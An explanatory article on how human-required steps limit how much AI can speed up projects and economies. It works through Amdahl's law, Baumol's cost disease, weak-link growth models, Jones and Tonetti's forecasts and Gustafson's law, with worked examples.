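# Human bottlenecks as a limit on how much AI can speed things up

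## The argument and Amdahl's arithmetic

A human bottleneck is a step that only a person can or may perform, in a process whose other steps machines could do faster. It limits how soon the process can finish, however fast the machines become. People discussing AI use the idea mainly to check forecasts. AI models now do many individual tasks in minutes that used to take people hours, and some forecasters expect research, business and whole economies to speed up to match. Sceptics answer that a task is only one part of a process, and that the human parts will keep their old pace.

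Two older ideas lie behind the argument. The first, from economics, is William Baumol's "cost disease", the finding that sectors whose productivity stagnates take a growing share of spending and hold back overall growth. The second, from computer engineering, is Amdahl's law, which supplies the arithmetic. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had cited the law when discussing jobs. If AI automates most of a job, the part left to the human becomes the constraint.

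### The premises

The economist Tyler Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, takes an example from medicine. Suppose AI multiplies the rate of good ideas for drugs by ten. The Food and Drug Administration, the American regulator, still has to approve each drug, and until it works faster the rate of approval is what counts. Spelled out, the reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

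1. Most processes that people value contain human-required steps: steps that a person must perform because AI cannot, or because law, trust or custom demands a person.
2. Human-required steps run at human speed.
3. They are serial. Each has to finish before the next step can start, so its duration adds to the total.
4. Therefore the whole process has a largest possible speedup, a ceiling, and no improvement in AI alone can raise it.

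Speedup here means old elapsed time divided by new elapsed time for the same finished result. A job that shrinks from ten weeks to two has a speedup of 5.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so critics dispute the premises. They can dispute that the work is serial by pointing out that many copies of an AI model can run at once, and dispute that a person must perform some of the steps by proposing to take people out of the process. The premise about human speed is also weaker than it looks. An official who receives a file with the evidence already sorted may decide in an afternoon instead of a week, even though AI doesn't make anyone read ten times faster.

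*Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, by the research group Epoch AI, illustrates the serial claim with engineers trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of extra engineers could do this in ten minutes, because someone has to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably for several rounds. Better tools could make the work less serial. An accurate simulator of the production line, for instance, would let the engineers test many changes at the same time.

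The argument also shows only that a ceiling exists, and that ceiling may be very high. If steps that require humans take up one percent of a process's time, eliminating the time spent on everything else would make the process a hundred times faster. Most of the disagreement is about how large the human share is, which only trials and time studies can settle.

### What Amdahl argued in 1967

Gene Amdahl was a computer architect at IBM and a leading designer of its System/360 machines. In April 1967 he defended the single fast processor at a conference in Atlantic City. His paper, Amdahl (1967), opens with a complaint about "prophets" who had said for over a decade that the single computer had reached its limits and that real advances would come only from linking many computers together. His opponent in the debate was Daniel Slotnick, who championed ILLIAC IV, a machine planned to have 256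 processors all executing one stream of instructions.

Amdahl based his argument on data-management housekeeping, which made up about 40 percent of the instructions executed in production work, a fraction that had barely changed in ten years. He thought a system dedicated to one purpose might halve that fraction but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. Housekeeping also appeared to be sequential, so extra processors would not speed it up. He concluded that housekeeping alone would limit the overall speedup to between five and seven times. (Halving 40 percent leaves 20 percent, which gives a ceiling of 5; cutting it to a third leaves about 13 percent, which gives 7.5.) Irregular problems, with uneven boundaries or mixed materials, would slow a parallel machine by a further factor of roughly three to ten. He thought effort spent on parallel speed was wasted unless sequential speed improved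 by nearly the same amount.

The paper contains no equations. The formula was on Amdahl's slides, according to *Gene Amdahl* (2015), a colleague's tribute in HPCwire. In the talk he estimated that the operating system would use 25 to 45 percent of ILLIAC IV's processor cycles, so 64 processors would give a speedup of only two to four. Three years later Willis Ware printed the formula in a report for the RAND Corporation and called it "Amdahl's law".

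ILLIAC IV was estimated to cost $8 million in 1966, but by 1972 it had cost $31 million for a quarter of the planned machine. *Historical Perspective*, a survey of early parallel computers, puts its best performance at 15 million arithmetic operations a second, against a predicted 1,000 million for the full system. This is poor evidence for Amdahl's law, since a troubled project can miss its targets for many reasons. In *Compilers and More*, Wolfe (2015), a compiler engineer who used the law for years in his teaching, points out that parallel programs now reach far larger speedups than Amdahl foresaw, probably because his 40 percent figure for the sequential fraction was much too high. His formula still holds, but programmers learned to write programs with less sequential work. Current estimates of the human share of research or office work could be wrong in the same way.

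### The formula

Call the old elapsed time T, and let h be the human share, the fraction of T that human-required serial steps take up. The human steps then last hT and everything else lasts (1 − h)T. Now let AI do everything else k times faster. The human steps still last hT, the rest lasts (1 − h)T/k, and the new elapsed time is the sum of the two. Dividing the old time by the new, T cancels:

speedup = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

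As k grows without limit, the second term in the bracket vanishes and the speedup approaches 1/h. That is the ceiling.

Take a project of 100 days, of which 20 are human days: meetings, decisions, sign-offs. AI can do the work of the other 80.

| AI's speed on the rest (k) | Human days | Other days | Total days | Speedup | Human share of the new total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | 20 | 80 | 100 | 1 | 20% |
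| 10 | 20 | 8 | 28 | 3.6 | 71% |
| 100 | 20 | 0.8 | 20.8 | 4.8 | 96% |
| no limit | 20 | 0 | 20 | 5 | 100% |

The first tenfold improvement in AI saves 72 days and the second saves seven. At k = 10, the team would gain more by cutting the human part from 20 days to ten than by improving the AI further. That cut would shorten the project to 18 days, a speedup of 5.6, which no amount of extra AI could deliver while the human part still took 20 days. Before AI, the same cut would have shortened the project only from 100 days to 90. In the last column, the human share of project time rises from 20 to 96 percent, which illustrates Cowen's claim that human bottlenecks become more important as AI becomes more productive.

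Real projects have more than two kinds of step. If step i took a fraction wᵢ of the original time and now goes kᵢ times faster, the same reasoning gives

speedup = 1 / (w₁/k₁ + w₂/k₂ + … + wₙ/kₙ)

with kᵢ = 1 for any step that stays as slow as before. Mathematicians call this a weighted harmonic mean of the separate speedups. It is the right average when steps follow one another, as Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, explains, because a day saved in any step then counts the same towards the total. The harmonic mean is very hard on outliers. With ten steps of equal length, making one of them instantaneous raises the overall speed by only 11 percent. An ordinary average badly misleads here: in the 100-day project at k = 10 it would give 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1, or 8.2, when the true figure is 3.6.

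O'Reilly's *Amdahl’s Law* gives the example of a program with five equal parts that takes 500 seconds to run. Doubling the speed of two parts reduces the total to 400 seconds, and quadrupling their speed reduces it only to 350, because the other three parts still take 300 seconds.

The same arithmetic applies to office work, where it is easy to put the wrong k into the formula. In *What are the barriers to productivity growth at tech companies?*, Prajan (2026), a data scientist writing about his own job, reports speedups of two times or more when he asks a coding agent why two database queries disagree. That is only one part of moving a dashboard onto a new data system, which also involves meeting the engineers who run the system, getting a colleague's review, and waiting while another team adds a metric the system does not yet support. He finds that the more a task depends on other people,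 the less impressive the gain. His account is one person's impression, with no timings, but it shows how a large k on one part of a task can produce only a small gain on the whole.

Some slow steps don't depend on people. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI could address perhaps 30 percent of what holds up commercial aviation, which would limit the speedup to a factor of about 1.4. The remaining 70 percent includes human steps, such as persuading regulators and retraining pilots, but also physical ones, such as building prototypes, running thousands of hours of tests and replacing whole fleets. Cowen's list of limiting factors, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), includes energy and data as well as regulation and sluggish institutions. Non-human constraints need their own terms in the sum, so the human ceiling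 1/h is an upper limit, and a process that relies heavily on physical testing and manufacturing will stay well below it.

### What the formula takes for granted

Amdahl's law gives a limit on speedup, and Wolfe warns against treating it as a prediction of performance. The limit holds only when the law's assumptions do. Three of them matter for human work: the job stays the same, the human share stays the same, and the steps do not overlap.

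The assumption of a fixed job often fails. In Wolfe's example, weather forecasters have two to four hours to produce the daily forecast, and they use a faster computer to make a more precise forecast in the same time. Gustafson's law, a rival formula, measures speedup by the size of the job that fits into a fixed time. Companies that adopt AI also change their work. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected to measures of AI's contribution because a company with AI takes on work it would never have done by hand. In that case, there is no "same finished result" to time before and after adopting AI.

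Whether a bigger job escapes the ceiling depends on whether the human part grows with it. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) proposes a model in which it does. In this model, a task consists of many small decisions, and a fraction of them are novel, meaning that the AI's existing knowledge doesn't cover them. People have to specify what they want, check the result and correct the errors, and all three grow with the size of the task. Liang assumes this growth and does not measure it, so the model is best read as an account of when a bigger job fails to escape the ceiling.

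The assumption that the human share stays constant is just as doubtful, because AI can shorten or lengthen the human part. People can decide faster when the material is well prepared, but someone also has to check what the AI produced, a step the old process didn't have. If checking adds five days to the 100-day project, then at k = 10 the project takes 33 days, the speedup is 3.0, and the ceiling drops from 5 to 4.

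Overlapping human and AI work helps less than one might expect. If people and AI in the example work at the same time wherever they can, the eight AI days at best fit within the 20 human days, so the project still takes 20 days, the limit set by the human work. It could finish sooner only if human steps overlapped with each other, as when two reviewers read different halves of a design in the same week.

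### Elapsed time, throughput and the longest chain

Everything so far concerns elapsed time, which is how long one job takes from start to finish. Throughput is the number of jobs an organisation finishes per week or month. A firm with ten teams can run ten of the 28-day projects at once and finish all ten in 28 days, but no customer gets a result before day 28. Hiring more people can raise throughput almost without limit, but it may not shorten any single project.

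Popular accounts of Amdahl's law tend to confuse throughput with elapsed time. Fortune's article explains the law as saying that a system's slowest component limits its speed. That is true of throughput, because on a production line the stage with the least capacity sets the weekly output. But when steps happen one after another, the elapsed time is the sum of their durations. A project with twenty consecutive one-day sign-offs takes at least twenty days, even though none of them is especially slow.

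A shortage of reviewers first limits throughput, but it soon adds to elapsed time too, because unreviewed work queues up. In June 2026 The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had become the constraint inside Anthropic as its model Claude wrote more of the code, and that the company called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. If, for example, AI drafts 50 changes a week and reviewers get through 30, the backlog grows by 20 a week. After ten weeks 200 changes are waiting, and a new one waits almost seven weeks for a review that may take an hour.

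Producing more drafts can even reduce the number of finished changes. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) makes this point about computer chip design, where an AI agent can generate more variants than the test software or the engineers can inspect. Wang distinguishes the time to make a candidate design, the time to establish that it is acceptable, and the time to commit it to physical hardware. AI has mostly shortened the first. Wang prefers to measure the time to an accepted change, which seems right, though the paper is an argument with a synthetic example and reports no measurements from real chip projects.

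Most projects are networks of steps, some of which run side by side. The longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before sets the shortest possible elapsed time. Programmers call the length of that chain the span, and the total of all the steps the work. *Refocusing Amdahl's Law* (Teodorescu, 2020) gives an example with 18 one-second units of work, whose longest chain is six units. No number of processors can finish in less than six seconds, so the speedup cannot exceed 3. A cruder calculation that counts only the first and last units as serial would give a ceiling of 9.

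A slow human approval outside the longest chain doesn't delay the project, so an estimate that counts it will make the ceiling look too low. But speeding up other steps can change which chain is longest. Suppose the 100-day project also needs a permit that takes an official 40 days to issue. The team used to apply on the first day, and the permit arrived during the 80 days of design work, so it delayed nothing. If AI does the design work in eight days, the permit still arrives on day 40, the 20 human days follow, and the project takes 60 days. The speedup is 1.7, whereas the formula with h at 20 percent gives 3.6. Estimates of the human share based on old schedules will miss steps like this, which caused no delay under those schedules.

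### Why a step needs a person

Human-required steps differ in what makes them human, and the remedy differs accordingly.

Sometimes AI lacks the ability to do a task. No AI system can yet trace a leak behind a bathroom wall in an ordinary house, as a plumber can. In office work, the missing ability is often harder to name. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to hand AI anything they understand well enough to specify as a task, and to keep the work between tasks, which is hard to formalise but still essential. This prediction could fail if better models acquire the ability to do that work.

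Other steps need a person because the law or some authority requires one. A couple cannot marry without a registrar or someone else authorized to marry them, however simple the words of the ceremony. Science has many such steps. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists legal agreements between universities, approvals for access to protected genomic data, and visas for foreign trainees, all of which can take months. A more capable model does not shorten these waits unless the institution in charge lets it do some of the work or changes the rule.

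In other cases no rule requires a human, but the other party wants one. Parents choosing a childminder want to meet her, even if her references are perfect. A large customer may sign a contract only after dinner with someone from the firm. These steps remain necessary for as long as the other side insists on them. Habits of trust can change in a few years or last for generations, and the quality of the AI is only one of several influences on them.

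Finally, some steps happen inside a person. A learner driver has to do the learning, a broken wrist has to knit, and a patient deciding about an operation has to understand the risks and agree to them. AI may teach or explain better, and may help find a drug that speeds healing, but it cannot take the step for them. Blekhman notes that training a scientist to work independently takes years. A company can also be limited by how fast its users adapt. The software developer Płaza (2026), in *LLMs*, gives the invented example of a company whose AI agents ship 79 new features a week to users who can absorb perhaps seven, because the users still have to read, learn and give up habits they have had for eleven years.

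A step may need a human for several of these reasons at once. An engineer may review AI-written code because the model still makes mistakes, because company rules require a second person to check it, and because someone on the team has to understand the system when it breaks. Even if the model stopped making mistakes, the other two reasons would remain.

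## Economic theory: Baumol's cost disease and weak links

Amdahl's law describes a single job, but across an economy, when machines take over some jobs, workers move to others and prices change. In 1967 Baumol built a small model of how these changes affect growth. Most economic writing on AI and human bottlenecks still starts from it.

### Baumol's two sectors

Baumol's model has one sector whose productivity grows and one whose productivity stands still. Coey (2025), in *Beware arguments from cost disease*, a blog essay, works through a version in which the economy produces only houses and computer code. Put 100 workers into it and make four assumptions:

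1. A builder completes one house a year, now and always.
2. A coder starts at one program a year, and coders' productivity grows steadily.
3. Workers can change sector whenever they like, so both sectors have to pay the same wage.
4. People want one program for each house, and a surplus of either is no use to them.

At first, 50 people build houses and 50 write programs. Once coders are ten times as productive, 50 of them could write 500 programs, but 50 houses need only 50 programs. So workers move into building until the two outputs match again, at about 91 builders and nine coders.

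| Programs per coder per year | Coders | Builders | Output of each product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| no limit | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The economy's growth rate equals the growth rate of coders' productivity multiplied by the share of workers who still write code. If coders' productivity grows 10 percent a year, the economy's annual growth rate is about 5 percent in the first year, less than 1 percent after 24 years and 0.1 percent after 48 years. By then coders are a hundred times as productive, but total output has not quite doubled.

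In this simple example of the cost disease, both sectors pay the same wage, so prices are proportional to the labour each product takes. At the start, a house costs as much as a program. When a coder can write ten programs a year, a house costs ten times as much as a program, although builders work as well as before. Households now spend 91 percent of their money on houses.

Baumol's best-known example is a string quartet. A Beethoven quartet takes four musicians as long to play today as it did in Beethoven's lifetime. Their pay still has to roughly keep up with pay elsewhere, or they would find other work, so a concert ticket gets more expensive compared with a shirt or a clock. Coey finds the example ironic, because recordings and broadcasts now give listeners much of what a live performance does. Baumol himself described the mass media as close substitutes for live performance in the 1967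 paper.

The assumption of fixed proportions needs loosening. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how much people switch between goods when relative prices change. If the price of code falls by 10 percent relative to houses, people buy roughly 10σ percent more code relative to houses. At σ = 0 they buy in fixed proportions, as in the table. At σ = 0.2 they buy about 2 percent more, which doesn't make up for the lower price, so the share of their spending that goes to code falls. At σ above 1 the share rises.

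Coey explains that for any σ below 1, workers still move into building and growth still falls to zero, even though the output of code now rises without limit. Code adds less and less to overall growth because national accounts weight the growth of each product by its share of spending, and code's share shrinks towards zero.

### From sectors to tasks

AI takes over tasks within an industry more often than it takes over a whole industry, so later economists rebuilt the model around tasks. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 book chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones, describes an economy that needs many tasks. Workers do each task until machines can, and then capital does it. The chapter sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, below 1, so no amount of one task can fully replace another, and the scarcest tasks limit total output.

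Economists call such tasks weak links. The idea draws heavily on Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. Conversable Economist, the blog of journal editor Timothy Taylor, compares a weak link to the one car part that cannot withstand 300 miles an hour when all the others can.

In this model, the share of national income that goes to the owners of machines rises with each newly automated task. But it falls as machines accumulate, because their products get cheaper and, with σ below 1, people spend a smaller part of their income on them. Aghion and his co-authors work out a case in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Growth is then steady, and the machshare of income going to machine owners rises from zero to about a third and stays there. Workers continue to earn about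 two-thirds, even as the fraction of tasks they do shrinks towards zero.

That result is the model's main appeal. Machines have taken over work since the Industrial Revolution, yet the American growth rate and the split of income between labour and capital changed little over most of the twentieth century. Joseph Zeira's earlier model, in which σ is effectively 1, implies that growth and capital's share of income should both have risen.

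Charles Jones, one of the chapter's three authors, has since presented the argument to a wider audience in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026). He points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices quickly, but someone must still decide which matrix to invert. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that medical schools should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more. In slides for a talk in May 2026, Jones used weak links to explain why, since reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Jones does expect wages to fall where machines take over every task in a job, and gives Uber drivers as his example. He has a stake in the subject because he has been on leave from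 Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026, according to the author's note to the published article.

### The ceiling on output

The task model also has a ceiling. Let h now stand for the human-required tasks' share of total cost, and let machines become infinitely productive at everything else. Write H for the output of the human tasks, M for the output of the machine tasks, and a and b for their weights. Total output Y is then

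Y = (a·H^ρ + b·M^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

For σ below 1, ρ is negative. At σ = 0.2, for instance, ρ is −4. The ceiling follows in three steps:

1. In a competitive market, the human tasks' share of cost equals their share of the bracket, so a·H^ρ = h·Y^ρ.
2. Let M grow without limit. Because ρ is negative, M^ρ shrinks to zero and only the human term remains. The new output therefore satisfies Y_new^ρ = a·H^ρ = h·Y_old^ρ.
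3. Take both sides to the power 1/ρ. This gives Y_new/Y_old = h^(1/ρ), which is h^(−σ/(1−σ)).

That ceiling applies if workers cannot move, so H stays fixed. Now suppose they can move. At the start, people do all the work, and a share h of them do the human tasks. When machines take over the other tasks, everyone moves into the human tasks. H then rises by a factor of 1/h, and the ceiling rises by the same factor, to h^(−1/(1−σ)).

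With h = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, output can rise to at most 1.8 times its original level if workers stay put and about 18 times if they move. The table shows how these two limits change with σ when h is 0.1.

| σ | Ceiling if workers cannot move | Ceiling if workers can move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 or more | none | none |

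Amdahl's ceiling for a human share of 0.1 is 10, which appears once in each column. If workers can move, it appears at σ = 0, which is Baumol's economy of houses and code. There the two models agree at every level of productivity, not only at the ceiling. For example, when coders become ten times as productive, output rises from 50 to 90.9, a factor of 1.82, and Amdahl's formula with h = 0.5 and k = 10 also gives 1.82. An hour that a worker no longer spends on code goes into building houses, just as an hour saved on the machine steps of a project lets the next human step start an hour sooner. If workers cannot move, the 10 appears at σ = 0.5, but only because the exponent σ/(1−σ) happens to equal 1 there.

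When σ is 1 or higher, ρ is zero or positive. More machine output can then make up for scarce human work, however scarce it is, so output has no ceiling.

A ceiling should not be quoted without its σ, because the ceiling depends heavily on it. With mobile workers and a human share of 10 percent, the ceiling in the table rises from 18 at σ = 0.2 to 10,000 at σ = 0.75. For software, researchers have estimated a σ of about 0.25, which is near the top of the table.

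Whether workers can change jobs matters nearly as much. Jones often says that unlimited free software would make the United States only 2 percent richer, because software is about 2 percent of the economy. That figure assumes that σ = 0.5 and that workers stay in their current jobs. At σ = 0.3, the gain is under 1 percent. Unlimited cognitive work, replacing human labour that now earns a third of national income, would add only about 19 percent at the same σ.

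These figures are best read as short-run numbers. If the office workers displaced by AI, half of the workforce, all moved into the remaining work and the stock of machines did not change, the same formula would give a gain of about 48 percent. An accountant can't become an electrician in a month, so the lower figure fits the first years after such a change, and the higher one fits perhaps a decade or two later.

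### Why output and elapsed time need separate estimates

Amdahl's law and Baumol's model share some algebra, but they describe different limits. Amdahl's law describes how soon one job can finish. It doesn't involve wages or prices, or require anyone to change occupation. Baumol's model describes how fast a whole economy can grow, given what people buy and where they work, and doesn't specify how long any job takes. When the coders become builders, the economy produces nearly twice as many houses a year, but each house takes as long to build as before.

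A step's share of cost can also be very different from its share of elapsed time, so a small human share of one is no evidence of a small human share of the other. A building permit may cost 1 percent of the price of a house but account for half the time between buying the land and moving in. Night staff make up much of the cost of a care home but delay nothing. Forecasting national income requires the cost shares, while forecasting when a new drug will reach patients requires the schedule.

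Growth models mostly leave out delays. In the model that Jones built with Christopher Tonetti, doubling the resources for research immediately doubles the flow of new ideas, and there is no equivalent of a clinical trial that has to run for five years. Where research does have such steps, the delay adds to the economic limits.

### Jones and Tonetti's forecasts

*Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to put numbers and dates on weak links. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued it as a working paper in November 2026, after several drafts with different numbers. In the March 2026 draft, machines improve at each task at one rate and people at a slower one. A firm hands a task to machines when that becomes cheaper. New ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research, which produces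 more ideas.

The draft sets σ at 0.3. Published estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper bounds because firms in those data could also shift tasks from people to machines, which makes capital and labour look easier to swap than tasks are. They also point to computers, which became vastly cheaper after 2000 while their share of business income fell from about 4.3 to 3.0 percent, as it should if σ is below 1. The fall is fairly good evidence because computers also took over new tasks in those years, which pushes their share up.

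To estimate the rate of automation, Jones and Tonetti had OpenAI's Deep Research tool list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. By its estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. This means that machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. In the computer industry, the rate was about 4 percent.

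From these figures they conclude that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same kind of work. If machines had kept improving after 1950 without taking over any new tasks, at least 87 percent of the later productivity growth would have been lost, because getting better at the same tasks adds little when other tasks limit output.

These results depend heavily on an estimate of the rate of automation that Jones and Tonetti took from a chatbot's reading of economic history, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate was half what they measured, their minimum for the gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

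They run two scenarios for the future. In one, machines keep improving as they have in private business since 1950. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

| | As in private business | As in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of machines over people in yearly improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Human tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | about 4% |
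| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Growth explosion | none within 75 years | before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

A growth explosion here means that growth accelerates until the model's income becomes infinite at a definite date. No real economy could have infinite income, so the date is better understood as the point at which human tasks stop limiting growth in the model.

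In the slower scenario, incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than they would be if growth had stayed constant. Jones and Tonetti also vary the share of tasks that machines can never do. If that share is 3 percent, then, as Baumol predicted, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which they assume is 0.5 percent a year. If it is zero, growth explodes or becomes very fast. Whether the share is 3 percent or zero hardly affects incomes for 75 years in the slower scenario, but it matters within about 35 years in the faster one.

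The ceiling formula helps explain why the two scenarios differ so much. If h counts tasks of equal weight and shrinks by x percent a year, then h^(−1/(1−σ)) grows by x/(1−σ) percent a year, because the same workers concentrate on fewer tasks. With x = 1.7 and σ = 0.3, that is 2.4 percent a year, close to the long-run growth of American labour productivity. Jones and Tonetti's rough test for an explosion adds 0.5 percentage points to this rate for people's own improvement, then divides the sum by the economy's growth rate of 3 percent. Above a threshold of 1, each round of new ideas leads to a larger one. The slower scenario scores about 1 and the faster one about 2.

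The forecasts changed over the year. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti forecast output 4 percent above its old trend by 2040 and 19 percent above it by 2060. In his May slides, Jones kept the slower scenario, which assumes that AI does not change the pace of automation, much as it was in March. He renamed the faster scenario "Moore's Law Everywhere" and had its growth reaching 13 percent, which the blog Bayesian Investor dates to 2040. That is more than three percentage points above the March growth forecast for the same year.

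### The critics and the economists' answers

Coey accepts Baumol's arithmetic but disagrees that zero growth would look like today's economy on the edge of a recession. In the model, growth stops because code has become so abundant that it costs almost nothing, and people may be far richer by then. Coey compares this with artificial light, whose price fell enormously over two centuries. William Nordhaus showed that most of the benefit never appeared in measured output.

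Under the ceiling formula, Coey's point is stronger when the human share is small. With a human share of 10 percent, σ of 0.2 and mobile workers, people become 18 times richer before growth stops, which would be a transformation. With a human share of 50 percent and the same σ, they become only 2.4 times richer. An individual industry can change radically in either case. Jones would probably not object, since he says AI is likely to be the most transformative technology of the modern era and disputes only how soon the gains will come.

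Coey also doubts that σ is constant. When one product becomes very cheap and another stays expensive, inventors can profit by finding a cheap substitute for the expensive one, as the record industry did for live string quartets. The exception is work that people value because a human does it. A recording can replace most of a concert, but not the live performer for someone who specifically wants one. Nobody knows how much of future spending will go to such work.

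In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) lists things missing from the model in Jones and Tonetti's January draft. The model's stock of ideas improves machines at all tasks together, whereas in practice companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no digital workers, meaning AI systems that companies could add to the workforce far faster than a population grows.

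These objections are not equally strong. Companies have had good reason to aim research at expensive human work since 1950, and the measured rate of 1.7 percent a year already includes the results. In Jones and Tonetti's terms, a digital worker is a machine, so it relieves a bottleneck only if it can do the tasks that still need people. The missing loop is a more serious objection, because if AI speeds up the research that makes AI more capable, rates of automation from the past seventy years may be a poor guide to the next twenty.

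The Bayesian Investor blogger, who heard Jones speak at a conference, reports that the newer version of the model sets σ at 0.2 and the automation rate at about 2 percent a year. The blogger attributes the slow growth Jones predicts almost entirely to the low σ. This parameter describes how badly scarce human work holds back everything else, so the blogger argues that it will stop mattering once machines do that work too, because the work will no longer be scarce. The blogger expects robots to match a typical person at general labour by about 2030, and economic growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

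Jones and Tonetti agree with the blogger on the principle. Growth explodes in their simulations once machines have taken over the last weak links, and Jones writes that it could pass 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all of them. But the blogger is wrong to attribute the slow growth to σ alone. The March draft's two scenarios have the same σ, yet growth explodes before 2060 in one and stays slow in the other. The difference comes from how fast machines improve, so the main dispute is about timing.

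Jones and Tonetti name some tasks that they expect people to keep doing for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger expects AI to do better than people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks the economy needs for growth. As evidence, the blogger cites the research group METR's finding that AI systems can complete rapidly longer tasks, along with similar trends in other tests of cognitive work. One can fairly object that Jones and Tonetti's data stop between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this progress. But physical tasks such as wiring a house also depend on better robots, and the blogger offers much less evidence that those are coming.

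*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives some theoretical support to the idea that automation spreads. In its model, data from one task can help automate others. If every task can receive useful data from every other, directly or through other tasks, the share of tasks that people do shrinks to zero in the long run, even if data is much less useful for some tasks than for others. That would eliminate the 3 percent of tasks that people permanently keep in Jones and Tonetti's gloomier case, but it does not establish how long the process would take.

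Other economists think double-digit growth will take a while even if AI improves very fast. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, say that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they still call growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest a baseline of 4 to 5 percent, which is at least double the American average of the past 150 years and less than a sixth of the blogger's forecast.

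Bayesian Investor also objects that Jones assumes production needs a fixed list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti do assume this, and they defend it by counting new methods as new ways to do old tasks. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. They add that when tasks are weak links, a longer list of essential tasks could easily lower output, because each added task can hold up the rest. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version in which new products bring new tasks, and found that it gave many of the same predictions.

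This answers the worry that the list of tasks might grow, but the blogger argues something closer to the opposite, that tasks can drop off it. The blogger allows that dementia care and professional sport may always need people, but says Elon Musk could expand his companies without either. Jones and Tonetti's model cannot represent that possibility, because it has a single final product that requires every task, and research and new machines are made from that product. In an economy where robots mined the ore, built the factories and assembled more robots, industry could grow very fast while nursing and teaching stayed as they are. National income would then depend on how much of total spending went to the robots' sector.

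## First reply: many AI instances in parallel

Amdahl's ceiling applies to a single job. A company that runs thousands of instances of an AI model (separate copies working at the same time) can start thousands of jobs, and how long each one takes may not matter. Suppose a firm starts ten of the 28-day projects from Amdahl's example every morning. No projects finish for the first four weeks, but after that ten finish every day. Patients don't care which of a thousand research projects produced their medicine, so for many purposes running many projects in parallel is as good as making each one faster.

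Even with many instances, each project still contains 20 days of human work, so finishing ten a day keeps 200 people busy. The delay is also a one-off only if the projects don't need each other's results. If each project builds on the one before, five of them take 140 days however many instances the firm runs. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates teams of AI agents on networks of dependent steps, where an extra agent helps only while there is a step that is ready to start and that no other agent is working on.

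Instances can also split the work of a single project. This raises k, the speed of the non-human part, which Amdahl's formula already includes. The reply therefore has to depend on doing more projects, or bigger ones.

### Gustafson's law

John Gustafson, a computer scientist at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, argued for bigger jobs in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988), which reported results from a machine with 1,024 processors. The serial part of his three programs took between 0.4 and 0.8 percent of the time, for which Amdahl's formula gives speedups of roughly 110 to 200. Gustafson reported speedups of 1,021 for calculating stresses in a beam, 1,020 for simulating surface waves and 1,016 for simulating unstable fluid flow.

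He got there as Wolfe's weather forecasters do, by using the extra speed for larger problems, with a finer grid or more time steps, instead of for shorter runs. Loading the program and starting it up take roughly the same time whatever the grid. So Gustafson held the running time constant and let the job grow. Let N be the number of processors and s′ the serial part's share of the running time on the parallel machine. In one unit of time the machine does s′ of serial work, and each of the N processors does 1 − s′ of parallel work. A single processor would need the sum of all this:

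scaled speedup = s′ + (1 − s′)N

Suppose a team has 100 days. Human steps take 20, and ten AI instances work in parallel for the other 80, doing 800 days' worth of work. One instance would have needed 820 days for the whole job, including the human steps, so the scaled speedup is 8.2. The team gets ten times as much analysis as it would with one instance, but still has to wait until day 100 for it. The speedup assumes that the human steps still take 20 days with ten times as much material to discuss and sign off.

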